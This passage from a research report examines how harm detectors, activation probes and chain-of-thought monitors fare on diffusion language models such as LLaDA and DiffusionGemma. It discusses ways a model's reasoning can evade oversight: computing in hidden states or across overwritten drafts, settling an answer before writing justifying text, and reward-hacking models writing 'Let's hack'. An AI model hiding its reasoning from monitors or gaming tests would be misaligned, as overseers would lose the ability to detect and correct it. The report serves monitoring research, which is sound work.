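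*TRE* (2026) needs no training. It measures the entropy of each token at the step when the sampler commits it, and gives more weight to later steps. On three sets of factual questions, both *TRE* and *TraceDet* clearly outperformed detectors designed for left-to-right models. *TRE* also remained effective under four rules for choosing which tokens to keep. These results are evidence that such detectors lose accuracy when applied unchanged to diffusion models. However, entropy may be a poor guide to harm, because a model can generate a dangerous instruction with low entropy.

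The trace might also give a monitor advance warning. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found in *CreditDecoding* that diffusion models often predict the right token several steps before the sampler commits it. A monitor could score these predictions and act before harmful words become final. However, many predictions never become text, including the refusal words in LLaDA's unsafe answers. Rahimi and colleagues' detector relies on similar information, tracking internal signs of refusal at each step.

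### What carries over and what developers must rebuild

Checking the user's request works almost the same way in both kinds of model, because the request is complete before generation begins. However, LLaDA recomputes its activations for the prompt as the answer fills in, so a probe has to read them at a fixed point, such as the first step. A classifier that reads finished answers can also be used with either kind of model, since its only input is text. Developers would still need to check the accuracy of both methods on the new model and retrain any probe on that model's activations.

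When a model writes in blocks, a monitor can still check the answer during generation, one block at a time. Each finished block of DiffusionGemma's answer is final and depends only on the prompt and earlier blocks, so the monitor can check it before the user sees it. The wait is short because the model writes a block in about 0.17 seconds at 1,480 tokens per second. Some left-to-right systems already delay text too. Zhao and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with a method that holds 40 tokens in a buffer and rewrites unsafe passages. This raised Qwen3-4B's share of safe answers from 47.5% to 85.7%, with an average delay of about 70 tokens.

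Within a block, developers have to replace the pooling rule, the threshold and the training labels. Labels like those of Zhao and colleagues treat every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe, which makes no sense when a diffusion model can fill in a word like "Never" last and reverse the meaning of the sentence. These labels also cover only prefixes, while a diffusion model can leave blanks in any pattern. Training on random patterns of blanks, as Jeung and colleagues do, makes this variety manageable.

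Computation is a problem mainly for monitors that read text. A separate language model can reuse its earlier computation while an answer only grows, but it has to reread a block each time words in the middle change. Probes need much less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate model. Reading every position in each of 12 denoising steps would raise the probe's total to about 4.5 million operations per token, and the small model's 8 billion is still more than 1,700 times that.

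Current token-by-token monitors depend on an answer being written in order, because they need its beginning to be finished. The information they use probably depends less on that order, since probes also work on LLaDA's blank and half-finished answers. No one has tested whether a probe can reliably detect harm as it emerges in a half-finished answer; the best evidence so far concerns harmful requests and wrong answers.

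Researchers could test this directly with DiffusionGemma by training one probe on its finished answers and running it during both left-to-right and diffusion generation, with the threshold set so that false alarms are equally common in both. They would record how many harmful answers the probe catches and how much of each answer is already in place when it does. If the probe catches fewer in diffusion mode but its detection rate recovers when it waits for the end of each block, the order of writing is the likely cause. If the rate does not recover, the activations probably differ between the two modes, and the probe needs new training data.

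## Written reasoning as evidence of how a model reached its answer

Developers monitor a reasoning model's chain of thought as well as its answer. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have often written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Monitoring this text helps only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. The main argument that it does relies on how transformers generate text, so the argument may not hold for models that generate text in a different order or compute without writing.

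### Why long calculations pass through text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why written reasoning can be informative. Models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard tasks, and they tend to do so even when they don't need to. The second reason is weaker, because the tendency could disappear with further training or if a model learns that someone is reading its reasoning.

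A left-to-right transformer has to write intermediate tokens to do a calculation with more sequential steps than its layers allow. A result computed in one layer can influence only higher layers, at the same token or at later ones. If the network has D layers and each counts as one step, a calculation that stays inside the network has at most D sequential steps, however long the text is. Each written token re-enters the network at the bottom, so writing N tokens raises the limit to about N × D. With 40 layers and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the limit rises from 40 steps to about 40,000.

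A token also carries much less information than a model's activations. Choosing one of 50,000 tokens conveys at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, while 4,096 activations of 16 bits each hold 65,536 bits.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory when a task is hard enough, and that people can understand it by default. They do not claim the written reasoning is complete. A model could do the incriminating part of its reasoning in its activations and write only harmless steps, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

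### Which premises concern left-to-right writing

The argument needs four premises, and only one of them is about left-to-right generation:

| Premise | What it depends on | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| One pass allows only a fixed number of steps | The transformer's fixed depth | Networks that run the same layers repeatedly |
| Only tokens carry results back to the bottom layer | The network and the sampler | Networks that pass on a hidden state |
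| Every token stays in the text, in the order of writing | Left-to-right generation | Diffusion models |
| Words keep their ordinary meanings | Training | Models whose reasoning drifts away from readable language |

LLaDA meets the first two conditions, since each denoising step is one pass and only tokens carry over to the next. A calculation too long for one pass therefore has to go through committed tokens, as in an autoregressive model. But LLaDA does not generate tokens in a fixed order, so its finished text does not show whether it wrote a line of reasoning before or after the answer. A log of the denoising steps would show this.

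DiffusionGemma also weakens the second condition, because its predictions carry over between steps and it can overwrite accepted tokens. A calculation can therefore run through up to 48 passes without leaving a trace in the finished text. The draft digit that DiffusionGemma used and then replaced with "Gold" is a small example. Gemma 4 can do longer calculations, because it makes 256 passes to write the same number of tokens, but it has to put the intermediate results into words.

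The comparison by Engels and colleagues suggests that this difference has had little practical effect on monitoring so far, but the result could differ for a model trained to use its hidden steps more heavily.

### How much models can do without writing

Even a left-to-right model needs written reasoning only for problems too hard to solve in a single pass, and better models can do more in one pass. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as part of monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

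AISI gave models mathematics problems and measured how hard a problem they could solve without writing out any steps. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times estimate difficulty but don't show how many serial steps a model used, because a model could recall a known method or try several approaches in parallel.

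AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied the causes at OpenAI. They found that models reason better without writing when the base model has a lower perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text:

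perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ), for i = 1 to N.

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity is the aim of ordinary next-token training, so a developer can reduce the need for written reasoning just by training a better left-to-right model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, LessWrong, 2026) presents further evidence for this correlation.

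Wang, Low and colleagues also found that some changes to the architecture improve unwritten reasoning. They call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect written reasoning to become a less useful guide as models improve. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its working may still write it out, so this ability alone doesn't show that a monitor will miss anything.

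OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which tested earlier models such as GPT-5 Thinking, reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than checking only its actions and outputs. The GPT-6 Astra system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), reports that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models.

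GPT-6 Astra may also have more depth per token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes a report in *The Information*, based on an anonymous source, that the model runs some of its layers repeatedly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this but said that the model's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would keep the limit on sequential steps in a single pass fairly low. Even with that limit, better training can let the model solve harder problems in one pass by making each layer do more useful work.

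### Answers that settle before the reasoning does

A diffusion model predicts every blank at each step, so researchers can check whether it already has the answer while most of its reasoning is still blank.

*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* recorded when LLaDA's top predictions first matched the correct answers to GSM8K problems. Each response had 256 tokens. In some runs, the researchers also put the label "Answer:" into the response in advance, so that the model knew where the solution would go. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the correct answer had appeared by each point:

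| Decoding order | Label supplied | After a quarter of the steps | After half of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first, in blocks of 32 | No | 7.9 | 24.2 |
| Most confident first, in blocks of 32 | Yes | 59.7 | 75.8 |
| Random, in one block of 256 | No | 88.5 | 97.2 |
| Random, in one block of 256 | Yes | 94.6 | not given |

The experiment changed both the order and the block length, so either could explain the large difference between the two orders. With blocks of 32 tokens, the end of the response stays blank until the model has finished everything before it, whereas a single block lets the sampler commit tokens near the end from the first step.

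The label's effect suggests that LLaDA has often computed the answer before the answer's position in the text is settled. Without the label, that position depends on the length of the reasoning. The low figures in the first row may therefore understate how early the model could answer.

Other features of the measurement make early answers look more common. It includes only problems that LLaDA eventually got right, and it counts the first match even if the prediction later changed. In a separate test with 128-token responses, LLaDA scored 63.8% when it generated tokens in random order and 71.3% when it generated the most confident tokens first. The problems it still solves in random order may be the ones that need little reasoning.

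A model that reaches its answer early may still have used reasoning to get there. If LLaDA commits one token per step, it has made 64 passes after a quarter of the steps, and the 64 committed tokens may include intermediate results. Its prediction in the first step, when the whole response is blank, would better measure what it can do without written reasoning. A left-to-right model may also reach its answer early, which researchers can check by cutting its reasoning short and asking for the answer. Without that comparison, the results don't show that early answers are specific to diffusion models.

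Unlike an autoregressive model, a diffusion model can commit to its answer before it writes the reasoning above it. If the whole response is one block filled in random order, a one-token answer is equally likely to become final at any step, so on average half of the response is still blank at that point. With blocks of 32 tokens, an answer in the fifth block is written after the 128 tokens in the earlier blocks are final. Short blocks therefore keep most of the order that a reader expects. DiffusionGemma's 256-token blocks can hold an entire short solution, so they don't guarantee that order.

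The same paper uses early answers to speed up generation. Its method, Prophet, measures the gap between the logits of the top two predictions, averaged over the answer's positions. Prophet stops early and fills all the remaining blanks in one pass when the average gap reaches 7.5 in the first third of the steps, 5 in the middle third or 2.5 in the last third. These gaps correspond to odds of about 1,800, 150 and 12 to 1 for the top prediction over the second.

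On GSM8K, Prophet stopped LLaDA after about 160 steps instead of 256, and accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for the full run. Up to 96 positions were still blank at that point, although many may have been padding. If any were then filled with reasoning, the model wrote that reasoning after its answer had effectively settled, so it cannot be a record of how the model reached the answer.

Most of the steps before that point seem to matter. LLaDA solved 7.7% of the problems with a fixed limit of 16 steps and 22.5% with 32. Some of the loss at these limits comes from committing many tokens at once, so the gain from delaying the answer slot in *Answer First, Reason Later* is better evidence that the reasoning contributes.

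### Testing whether the reasoning led to the answer

Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a prompt to an answer. In faithful reasoning, the prompt shapes the chain of thought, which then determines the answer. In unfaithful reasoning, the prompt can also affect the answer directly, and the chain of thought may be an explanation that played no part in producing the answer.

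A diffusion model adds a third route, in which the answer shapes the reasoning. Once LLaDA has fixed its answer, it may fill in the lines above it with reasoning that fits, much as GPT-4 justified its opening "No" in the snowballing experiment. Unlike GPT-4's text, LLaDA's finished text would not show a reader that the answer came before its justification.

No published study appears to have tested whether reasoning in diffusion models is faithful. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four standard tests for ordinary models: asking for the answer without reasoning, inserting mistakes into the reasoning, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with meaningless tokens. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, for example, the reasoning probably did not determine the answer.

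In a diffusion model, if the sampler has already committed the answer, a mistake inserted into the reasoning cannot change it. The model would then fail these tests even if reasoning it had committed earlier had produced the answer. Researchers would have to record when the model committed the answer and alter only reasoning committed before then. They could also apply the gradient test from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* at the step when the model commits the answer. That test compares how strongly the answer depends on the prompt and on the reasoning.

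Tests that use only the finished text would not show whether an explanation was written after the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model score reasoning for legibility, roughly how easy it is to follow, and coverage, roughly how much of the necessary reasoning it includes. An explanation written after the answer could score well on both.

### Reasoning in hidden states

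Some networks do long serial calculations without writing them out as text. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so its depth is no longer fixed. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) presents a looped model with 7 million parameters that solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. The model kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps, none of which produced readable text.

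In similar models, later loops sometimes overwrote correct deductions and undid finished solutions. A monitor that reads only text could not detect such a reversal. The evidence comes from a very small model trained on puzzles, so it shows that long hidden calculations are possible, but not that a large language model would use them in the same way.

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a left-to-right model that carries a hidden state from each token to the next. If the recurrent part has L layers, a calculation can pass through t × L layers over t tokens without going through the text. With 20 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 20,000 layers, compared with 20 in an ordinary 20-layer transformer. The model would still write one permanent token at a time, but it would no longer have to write out the intermediate steps of a long calculation. Zhang has not yet shown that the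 design improves reasoning.

### Verdict on written reasoning

A model can generate text left to right without putting its reasoning into words, as Zhang's design illustrates. Changing the decoding order also doesn't seem to remove the need for written reasoning, because LLaDA has to pass long calculations through tokens in any order. Among models that carry only tokens from one pass to the next, this need therefore probably doesn't depend on decoding order. This conclusion follows from how the models work, and no one has measured it across decoding orders.

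Treating the text above an answer as the steps that led to it assumes that the model wrote that text first. This is reasonable for a left-to-right model, although the model may have settled on the answer internally before writing it. A diffusion model can finalize the answer before the text above it, so a monitor also needs to know the order in which the tokens became final.

No one has tested whether a diffusion model's reasoning is faithful. Researchers could start with problems that LLaDA gets wrong in its first-step prediction but solves after reasoning. They would run each problem twice, filling the answer slot last in one run and first in the other, then ask readers to tell from the text alone which order was used. They would include only responses with correct answers, so that correctness couldn't reveal the order. If readers did no better than chance, the finished text would not be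 evidence of whether the reasoning came before the answer.
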